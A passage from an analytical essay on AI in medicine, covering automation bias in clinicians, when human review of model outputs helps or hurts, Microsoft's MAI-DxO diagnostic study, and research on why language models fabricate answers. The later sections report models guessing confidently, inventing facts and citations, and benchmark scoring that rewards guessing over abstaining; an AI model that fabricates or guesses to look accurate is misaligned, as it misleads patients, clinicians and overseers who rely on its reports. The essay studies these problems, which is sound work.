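An older form of advice had an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

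Both results are examples of automation bias. A suggestion gives the reader an answer before they have formed their own, and checking it takes effort that usually proves unnecessary. The review suggests that fluent, assured prose may make the bias stronger, but it found no study that tested this directly.

Experience helped the radiologists, which is a problem for the advisory position. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. The people who gain most from advice may therefore be the least able to reject it when it is wrong.

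Doctors can also trust a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, so the physicians with access had good advice available but made little use of it.

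### Why a better model may get worse checking

The share of outputs that are wrong and get past review is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is wrong in 2% of its outputs and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. Then 0.2% of outputs are wrong and get through. Now suppose a new model is wrong in only 0.2% of its outputs, and reviewers see so few errors that their attention slips and they catch only 40%. Then 0.12% of outputs are wrong and get through, so a tenfold drop in the model's error rate has cut the errors that get past review by less than half.

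| Model's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through, per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 20 |
| 0.4% | 40% | 24 |
| 0.2% | 40% | 12 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 2 |

If the new model were only five times better and reviewers caught 40% of its errors, more errors would get through than before. A 40% catch rate is plausible, since review stopped about 42% of the harmful advice from Penda's earlier tool.

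The uncertain step is the assumption that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. It is plausible because someone who checks 50 outputs a day from the 0.2% model meets an error about once every ten days, and on most days would miss no errors by signing without reading. But the experiments with planted errors didn't test this. They made 30% to 50% of the suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, which gave the doctors many chances to become suspicious. They show that wrong advice is persuasive, but they don't show how attention changes over months of good advice.

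### Loss of skill

A reviewer must also keep the skill to do the task. Someone who has spent years approving a model's diagnoses may no longer notice a bad one, and a trainee who starts with the model may never learn to. In their report of the randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance could erode clinicians' skills, and cite an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopies. The study is a reason for concern, but because it was observational, it can't easily separate the effect of the AI from other changes over the same period.

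The evidence from Penda is more encouraging. At the start of the 2025 study, the tool's first response was red for at least one part of the record in 45% of visits with clinicians who could see the alerts. That rate had fallen to 35% by the end, while the rate for their colleagues without access stayed between 45% and 50%. The clinicians had apparently learned to avoid mistakes that the tool used to flag. However, the study lasted under three months and did not measure how they performed once the tool was taken away. Penda's design may also protect skills better than most, because clinicians have to commit to an answer before the model comments on it.

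### What has helped

Teaching doctors about AI is not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had all taken the 20-hour course. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added warnings to the advice. Its 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. The researchers derived these ratings from three models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

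The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light is the more promising cue because it shows a busy reader where to look. But models from different developers can make the same mistake, and the light may then be green despite the error, giving physicians even less reason to check.

Penda got clinicians to pay attention to the alerts mainly through management. In the first weeks, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and the share was nearly as high among clinicians who could see the alerts as among those who could not. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues as coaches, and told each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The rate among clinicians who could see the alerts fell to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. The later randomised trial added no such incentives,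 which may partly explain why it found so little effect on patients.

However, ranking clinicians this way rewards them for agreeing with the model. When a treatment alert was still red at the end of a visit, the physicians who rated the notes found a treatment error 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, the clinician may well have been right to overrule the alert. Even when the light was green, the raters found treatment errors in 34% of visits.

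A hospital that relies on human review could measure how well its reviewers catch errors. It could add a few known errors to the model's drafts, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before they reach a patient. Reviewers would also see errors often enough to stay alert.

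## The case for judging models by their results

Supporters of the third position compare a model with whoever would otherwise make the decision. That may be a specialist, a tired doctor at the end of a night shift, or nobody. They argue that a model that makes mistakes can still be the right choice if it does less harm than the alternative, and that a hospital should drop human review if the review adds more errors than it removes.

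In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors expect models working alone to do better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use a model, at questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease. They think such systems could be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of the four have money at stake, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

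### What it costs to refuse a better system

Even without AI, medicine harms many people. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* cites estimates that misdiagnosis permanently disables or kills almost 800,000 patients a year in the United States. *DxDirector* puts the misdiagnosis rate in clinical practice at close to 20%.

The ethical argument is that someone whose cancer goes unnoticed is equally badly off whether a doctor or a model missed it. If a hospital rejects a model that would have found the cancer, that decision also harms a patient, although nobody can say which one. A patient harmed by a model is much easier to identify. Aeon's *Who should decide the role of AI in the future of medicine?* observes that people judge doctors' mistakes gently because doctors are only human, and argues that this is partly fair but also one reason society tolerates so much harm.

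The harm from refusing a model is the difference between the harm done without it and the harm done with it, not the full 800,000. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 patients a year and seriously harms 100 of them, and that it would harm 70 if it used a model. Waiting a year for better evidence then means 30 more people are seriously harmed. But if the estimate is wrong and the hospital would harm 130 with the model, waiting spares 30 people. How urgent it is to act therefore depends on how well the model's effect has been measured.

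Many people also think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, or that patients should be free to refuse treatment by a machine even if it is safer. Supporters can accept that patients may refuse, and ask for their consent. It is harder for them to accept that causing harm is worse, because they count both kinds of harm equally.

The most defensible version of the position is that a hospital should delegate a particular task to a model if trials on patients like its own have shown that the model alone causes less harm than its staff do, whether or not they use the model. The answer can therefore differ from place to place. The physician Robert Wachter, whose book Emanuel and colleagues criticise, expects AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class". Such care may still be an improvement for people who would otherwise see no doctor.

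### The MAI-DxO study

The most striking recent evidence is Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study and explains how the simulated cases work.

The study used 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or program making the diagnosis first reads two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding near the tonsils. Antimicrobial drugs have not relieved her symptoms. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

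A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request, such as one for a complete blood count rather than "blood work." Diagnosticians often request a test that the real patient never had. In pilot runs the Gatekeeper reported such results as unavailable, which revealed that the request was not leading toward the diagnosis. The later version instead generates a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

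A second language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, using a rubric that physicians wrote. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. Physicians regraded 112 answers and mostly agreed with the model's grades. When they disagreed, they usually thought the grade was too strict.

MAI-DxO is a program that directs an existing language model to write out a debate among five imaginary doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the others for consistency. The 2025 version gave these results:

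| Diagnostician (2025 version) | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, median 12 years' experience | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The costs are estimates from one US health system's price list. In its cheaper setting, the imaginary panel cost about 70% less than o3 alone but was only about one percentage point more accurate. Most of the lead over the physicians therefore came from the underlying model. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the 2026 results also depend heavily on which model the system uses, and the panel adds little in emergency cases.

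The physicians in the 2025 version worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which made the comparison unfair. The *Science* study partly corrected this by giving generalist physicians reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the very hard cases correctly, against 36% for these physicians. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, against 47% for the physicians. Park (2026), writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, adds that physicians without references solved 22% of the hard cases, so textbooks and web searches added 14 percentage points.

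Even with references, a lone generalist is a weak comparison for the hardest cases. Park notes that the news site TechCrunch criticized the comparison because hospitals would give such cases to specialists or a team. The emergency result matters more for delegation because its cases are closer to what doctors see every day.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. The findings are all given as accurate text, so nobody has to notice that a patient looks grey or is playing down how much they drink. A language model made up some of the test results. Each of the hard cases also ends in a diagnosis that journal editors thought worth publishing, so they can't show how often the system would suggest a rare disease for somebody with a cold. Some of the cases may have been in the models' training data. In 2025 the researchers kept the 56 newest cases separate for this reason,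 but that protection weakens as models with later training cutoffs are tested on the same cases.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study also did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

In other comparisons, the model's advantage depends on the doctors and the cases. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases, in an earlier *Science* study. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, expert physicians diagnosed 92% of emergency cases correctly and three versions of ChatGPT diagnosed 97% to 99%, but the researchers saw no clear evidence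 that the models were better. A model can improve little on experts who are handling cases they know well.

### When a doctor makes the result worse

Emanuel and colleagues argue that when a model alone does better than a doctor alone, using both is often less accurate than using the model by itself. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results in tasks where people had been better than the AI, but where the AI had been better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI by itself. The 2024 trial described earlier, in which the model alone did much better than doctors who had access to it, fits this pattern.

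A doctor who reviews a model's outputs can miss a wrong one or change a right one. Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the doctor corrects, and w the share of right outputs that the doctor makes wrong. After review, the share of wrong outputs is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w. Review therefore reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w.

Suppose a model is wrong in 20% of its outputs and a doctor who reviews them corrects half of the errors. Review then reduces errors as long as the doctor wrongly changes fewer than one in eight of the right outputs, which shouldn't be hard. If the model is wrong only 0.1% of the time and the doctor still corrects half of the errors, the limit falls to about one in 2,000. A doctor who wrongly changed one in every hundred right outputs would then correct 5 of the 10 errors in 10,000 outputs but add about 100 new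 ones. Emanuel makes the same point about a model that is right 99.9% of the time in an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026).

None of the diagnostic scores above reaches 99.9%, although two versions of ChatGPT scored 99% on one set of emergency cases. At 99%, a doctor who corrects half the errors must spoil fewer than about one in 200 of the right outputs to do more good than harm, which is demanding. At the 80% that MAI-DxO scored on Microsoft's emergency cases, a competent reviewer could easily do more good than harm. Hospitals can also limit w, for instance by requiring a second opinion before a doctor overrides the model, or by using a simple check that blocks only doses outside a fixed range.

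The best evidence from real patients is a study of 461 visits, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler describe in a reply that Wachter (2026) published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. An AI system questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and decided on treatment. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This weakens the case for the advisory position, but the physicians may not have read the AI's advice, and the study compared recommendations, not whether patients recovered.

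Some of the loss may come from inexperience. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI. Emanuel and colleagues are less hopeful, pointing out that in about three quarters of studies on the question, people distrusted algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. They also draw a parallel with chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. But unlike a chess program, which always has the full position, a doctor rarely has all the facts.

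### Driverless cars as a precedent

Driverless cars are a natural precedent, because a city can judge them by how often they injure people even if nobody can explain each steering decision. In the same reply, Emanuel and Baker-Butler write that people driving cars with automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. By that figure, Waymo's cars would cut those deaths by about 41% (1 − 1/1.7).

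A death rate is hard to measure directly. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so a fleet has to cover hundreds of millions of miles before its own count of deaths gives a reliable rate. Injuries are more common and provide evidence sooner, but estimating deaths from them requires assuming how often each kind of crash kills.

Cummings is more sceptical and stresses that all self-driving cars need remote human supervision. Their crash rate therefore reflects both the car and its remote helpers, and a company that dismissed the helpers could not assume the rate would stay the same. Cummings also raises phantom braking, a failure that is rare among attentive human drivers. But the crash rate includes collisions caused by phantom braking, so the problem doesn't refute a finding that the cars are safer overall.

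Self-driving cars are also not a precedent for generative models specifically. Cummings wrote in 2025 that the cars did not contain generative AI, "at least for now". Their example supports judging a learned system by its results, but this is harder to do in medicine. A collision is obvious at once, while a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the original consultation.

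Medicine can nevertheless produce this sort of evidence. Topol (2026) reports in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* that randomised trials have confirmed that AI can help read medical images more accurately. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI system to adjust their insulin reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. Given its date, that system was probably quite unlike today's language models, but a similar trial of a generative model could justify delegating that kind of task.

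### Rare and repeated errors

A system that makes fewer errors than physicians can still cause more deaths. In Microsoft's emergency cases, the physicians' error rate was 53% and MAI-DxO's was 20%. If one in 100 of the physicians' errors were fatal but one in 25 of MAI-DxO's, then among 10,000 patients the physicians would make 5,300 errors, 53 of them fatal, and MAI-DxO would make 2,000, 80 of them fatal. Microsoft's headline measure would not show this difference because it counts every grade below 4 as equally wrong, whether the diagnosis is in the right category or would lead to harmful care.

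Supporters can reply that hospitals should count harm rather than errors, as the narrow version of their position already requires. They are right, but severe errors are rare, so counting them requires far larger trials.

A model can also repeat the same error at every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's errors affect only that doctor's patients. In *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Darlene Alexander (2026) describes how researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center took real emergency records and paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, although only one of each pair later got worse. They asked AI models whom to treat first, then changed a single detail in the record. Across 221,556 tests, one stigmatising detail moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue. If this happens only to a small group of patients, a hospital's average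 accuracy will barely change.

Human staff have such prejudices too, and one model is easier to correct than thousands of nurses because a developer who finds the flaw can fix it everywhere at once. But the corrected model may have new flaws, and the old trial results no longer fully apply to it. Second opinions are also less useful when hospitals share a model, because a patient who goes to another hospital may get the same wrong answer.

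### Test cases and real patients

Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given "a curated set of facts", but doubts that patients can supply them. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were passing on somebody else's case. One described "the worst headache of my life" as a bad headache, which a person in that much pain probably would not do.

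This is a fair criticism, but it also applies to some of their own evidence. They cite a study in which physicians gave Google's system AMIE 97% favourable ratings for drawing out patients' complaints, against 50% for human doctors, but the patients were actors. The 461 real visits are a better answer to Wachter.

Vague complaints are probably the hardest test for triage systems. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, writes that these systems can be good at spotting someone at risk of a heart attack but fail a woman who says she is "just off". Written test cases are likely to understate this problem, because the people who write them usually know the diagnosis and so know which details matter.

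The physician Sumant Ranji raises a broader doubt in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Over the decades, some hospitals have improved on measurable steps, such as following guidelines, without their patients doing any better. Ranji's example is the randomised trial at Penda, which found better notes but no clear drop in treatment failures. The doubt also applies to the advisory position, since Penda's clinicians made the final decisions. It is a reason to demand trials that measure patient outcomes before adopting either arrangement.

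Wachter also thinks Emanuel and colleagues overlook what doctors do besides diagnosing and prescribing, and compares doctors to a hotel doorman. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover only later what else the doorman did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a less accurate doctor in charge, unlike keeping a doorman, kills people. But Wachter's point is a weaker objection to delegating single tasks than to replacing doctors, because a hospital could let a model choose the drug and still employ doctors to examine patients, explain their care and comfort them.

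### Someone to answer for the errors that remain

John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, says that physicians must stay in the loop and doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). If a model were shown to save more people with chest pain than physicians do, many patients might change their minds, though they would still want to know whom to turn to if it failed.

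Suppose the hospital in the earlier example adopts its model, and the number of seriously harmed patients falls from 100 to 70. The lower total justifies the policy, but it doesn't explain to any of those 70 patients why they received their dose. An institution could agree in advance to investigate every serious error, publish its findings and compensate the patient, whether or not anyone was at fault. That would provide much of what accountability requires, though not necessarily a reliable explanation of the dose.

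Few institutions are set up to do this. In a summary of the JAMA essay, epocrates notes that regulation and liability assume a supervising human, and that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician. Until that changes, a hospital that removes the doctor from a decision also removes the person who would be accountable under existing rules.

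## Why generative models fabricate

Cummings thinks developers will never eliminate fabrication, and several mathematical papers claim to prove this. A hospital might reasonably wait for a better model if fabrication is only a defect of current training, but if it is permanent, every future model will need safeguards too.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) offers the most complete explanation so far. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining produces the errors, and that the way developers grade models afterwards gives developers little reason to remove them. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI. The paper builds on the September 2025 preprint in which DeepSeek gave three false birthdays for Adam Kalai.

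### Why pretraining produces errors

A model can generate falsehoods even if its training text contains none. To show this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of deciding whether a finished text is valid.

Take all the plausible texts that a model might generate, and divide them into V valid ones and E errors. An honest "I don't know" is valid. The "is it valid?" problem is a test in which half the texts are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every text a probability. It passes a text as valid if the probability is above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. The share of the test that it gets wrong is its misclassification rate. The theorem is:

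error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error. The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half the test, so if there are E possible errors, each makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the model wrongly classifies an error as valid, its probability of generating that error is above 1/E, which is more than twice the error's share of the test.

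The model can also wrongly reject valid texts. Suppose the texts it rejects make up 30% of the training text. If its output resembles the training text in this respect, about 30% of its output will also be texts it would reject. Most of these must be errors, because there are only V valid texts and the model generates each rejected one with a probability of at most 1/E, so rejected valid texts make up at most V/E of its output.

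The term V/E is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, for which 364 dates are wrong. The term δ is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output that the model would classify as valid. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of miscalibration. Pretraining keeps it small, because if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts it classifies as valid, the training algorithm could improve its predictions by scaling all those probabilities down or up.

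The bound can be almost exact. For example, a model may have to name the birthday of someone whose birthday never appears in its training text. With no information about the date, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one, and gets exactly half the test wrong. Since δ is zero here, the bound is twice one half minus V/E, which is 363/364. The model's actual error rate is 364/365.

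A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never errs, but it is badly miscalibrated. If 10% of the answers in the training text are "I don't know", the model gives that answer 100% of the time instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9 and the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. This kind of miscalibration, a mismatch in how often the model generates certain texts, can therefore be desirable. A doctor needs a different kind of calibration, in which the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and a model could achieve that and still decline to answer.

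### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues can estimate the error rate for arbitrary facts from the training text alone. They use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in that text.

A model's training data might contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, including 20 million about people whose birthday appears only once. If one of the 100 million is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest don't give that person's birthday. A new question is in much the same position as the removed statement, so about 20% of new questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed. When the model has never seen a birthday, it can only guess, and a guess is right one time in 365. A calibrated base model (one that has had only pretraining) will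 therefore give a wrong date for about 20% of the questions.

The full theorem subtracts three terms: δ, a small term for lucky guesses, and a larger term for chance variation in the sample. With 100 million statements and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million it is under 8%, because the term for chance variation shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about the singleton rate, so with enough data the bound is close to the lowest error rate such a model can reach.

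The once-mentioned facts matter to this result because their number indicates how many other facts the training text left out. The result does not imply that models get the once-mentioned facts wrong, since a model could memorise all 20 million of them.

The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that people ask about each one as often as it appears in the training text. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, the error rate will be higher. Facts that the text repeats many times, such as national capitals, have a singleton rate near zero, so the theorem predicts no errors on them, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

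Thousands of documents repeat the standard adult dose of a common antibiotic, as they do the name of a capital city. The dose for a toddler on a blood-filtering machine rarely appears in documents, like an obscure person's birthday. But doses follow partly from pharmacology, so a good enough model could work one out without having seen it, which it could never do with a birthday.

### Other causes of errors

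Invented citations don't fit this explanation well. Authors and libraries list most publications in several places, so few references should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a simple database does.

The language models common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two, are a clear example of poor models. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model's prediction depends only on the words "out of", so it is the same for both sentences. If the model continues with "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong about the woman with probability 1 − q and about the man with probability q. The average error rate across the two sentences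 is one half whatever q is, so more training data would not help.

Today's models take in far more text but have similar weaknesses. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it gave 2 or 3 each time. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate in its input. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Assuming the two models had similar training data, the error came from V3 itself, and a better model removed it.

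The preprint lists three more causes:

- **Hard computation.** No practical amount of computing will decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, so a model that has to produce the message can only guess.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A model may have seen few questions like "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" and answer it wrongly for that reason.
- **Errors in the data.** Real training text contains mistakes and conspiracy theories, and base models repeat some of them. Later training removes many of the common ones.

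A developer can correct a false sentence in the training text or change how a model handles letters, but fixes like these can't supply a fact that the text never contained. When a question depends on such a fact, the only honest output is "I don't know."

### Why fabrication survives later training

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to stop them from stating falsehoods. The theorems allow this to work, because the new training can increase δ. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", and the best guess always scores better on average. For example, a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.1 points on average by guessing.

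"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know". They suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains fabrications.

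The effect is visible in two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it abstained more often. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

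Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple precaution on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a company competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave the precaution out.

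Most benchmarks reward guessing, but the evidence that this incentive explains why fabrication persists is indirect. Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different grading and compare how much each fabricated. GPT-5-mini also shows that developers can teach a model to abstain often without waiting for benchmarks to change, although scoring rules that reward abstention would make this more attractive commercially.

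### Whether fabrication is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) bases a broader claim on computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot calculate. It uses diagonalization, the method with which the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that some infinite sets are larger than others. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a short version of the proof. List all the models and all the possible questions. Then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

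| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer, by definition | no | no | yes |

Every model is wrong on at least one question, whatever its size or training. A similar construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. Mohsin and colleagues' printed proof of the second result contains a small error. It matches question k with model k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it contradicts each model only once. Taking the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on corrects the proof.

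In this proof, the mathematician chooses the correct answers after seeing the models' answers. If the second question is whether Paris is the capital of France and Model B answers "yes", the "correct" answer becomes "no". The theorem therefore shows that no model would be right in every conceivable world, without identifying anything a model gets wrong in the actual one. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives an example of a request that would defeat a real model, which is to write a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of writing, but no hospital needs to make that request of its dosing tool.

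The proof also counts any reply other than the chosen answer as wrong, even "I don't know". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* likewise treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete its paradoxical request. Kalai and colleagues disagree. In the preprint they describe a system made from a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and do calculations such as 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never fabricates, so they conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models.

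Both sides can be right because they count different things as failures. Kalai and colleagues' way of counting makes more sense for safety-critical decisions, because a doctor who reads an invented dose may give it to the patient. If the model answers "I don't know", the doctor loses a little time looking up the dose.

But the calculator and database avoid fabrication by answering very few questions. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work, which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either generate some invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text. That loss of range is easier to accept in a tool that only proposes antibiotic doses than in a general-purpose chatbot.

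Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem to argue that a language model must be wrong infinitely often. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a language model were wrong about only finitely many of these cases, a programmer could put the right answers for those cases in a table, use the model for the rest, and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They note that practical questions, such as whether a loop in some software will end, are versions of the same problem.

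However, the theorem allows only two answers, "stops" and "never stops". A checker could run the program for a million steps, answer "stops" if it has stopped by then, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would never be wrong, though it would often be unhelpful.

Another argument is that a finite model can't store every possible collection of facts without error, because there are more such collections than there are models of any fixed size. This assumes an unlimited supply of facts with no pattern to compress, but a hospital's antibiotics and their dose limits would fit in a spreadsheet.

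A generative model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely make errors in use. If one such question comes up once in two million queries, the next once in four million, and so on, together they come up once in a million queries. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for a similar conclusion.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the diagonal proof as a reason to manage fabrication with outside aids, such as human intervention or retrieval (giving the model documents found by search). That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the proof. A model combined with a search program and a fixed database is also a computable system, so the proof applies to it too.

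None of these theorems sets a minimum rate of fabrication for a narrow task such as dosing. The developer can limit the questions, supply the relevant facts and let the tool decline the rest. Doctors would then have to handle the declined cases, which would probably include the most difficult ones. The theorems do not establish whether a language model can recognise which cases to decline.

### What happens inside the models

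To abstain at the right times, a network needs an internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it can't. Researchers have found that such signals exist but often don't control the output.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) identifies features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of network activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traces how they influence one another. One set, active by default, makes the model reply that it has too little information. When a question names somebody familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this set and the model answers. When the name was the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin", the set stayed active and the model declined.

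The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and Claude quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. Because the researchers changed the features directly, this is evidence that the features cause the behaviour rather than just accompany it. The same misfire can happen naturally when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model generates a plausible answer.

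This could help explain some of the invented court cases, since a request for a ruling by a famous judge contains a familiar name whether or not the ruling exists. But Anthropic did not test legal questions. Its method also captures only a fraction of the network's computation, and takes hours of human work even for prompts of a few dozen words.

Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism by a related method. Strengthening a model's signals for unfamiliar names could make it refuse questions about well-known entities, and strengthening its signals for familiar names could make it invent details about unknown ones. They found these signals in a base model, but the same signals also controlled refusals in the chat version, so later training apparently used a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. A base model can therefore contain information about the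 limits of its knowledge even though pretraining doesn't teach it to abstain reliably.

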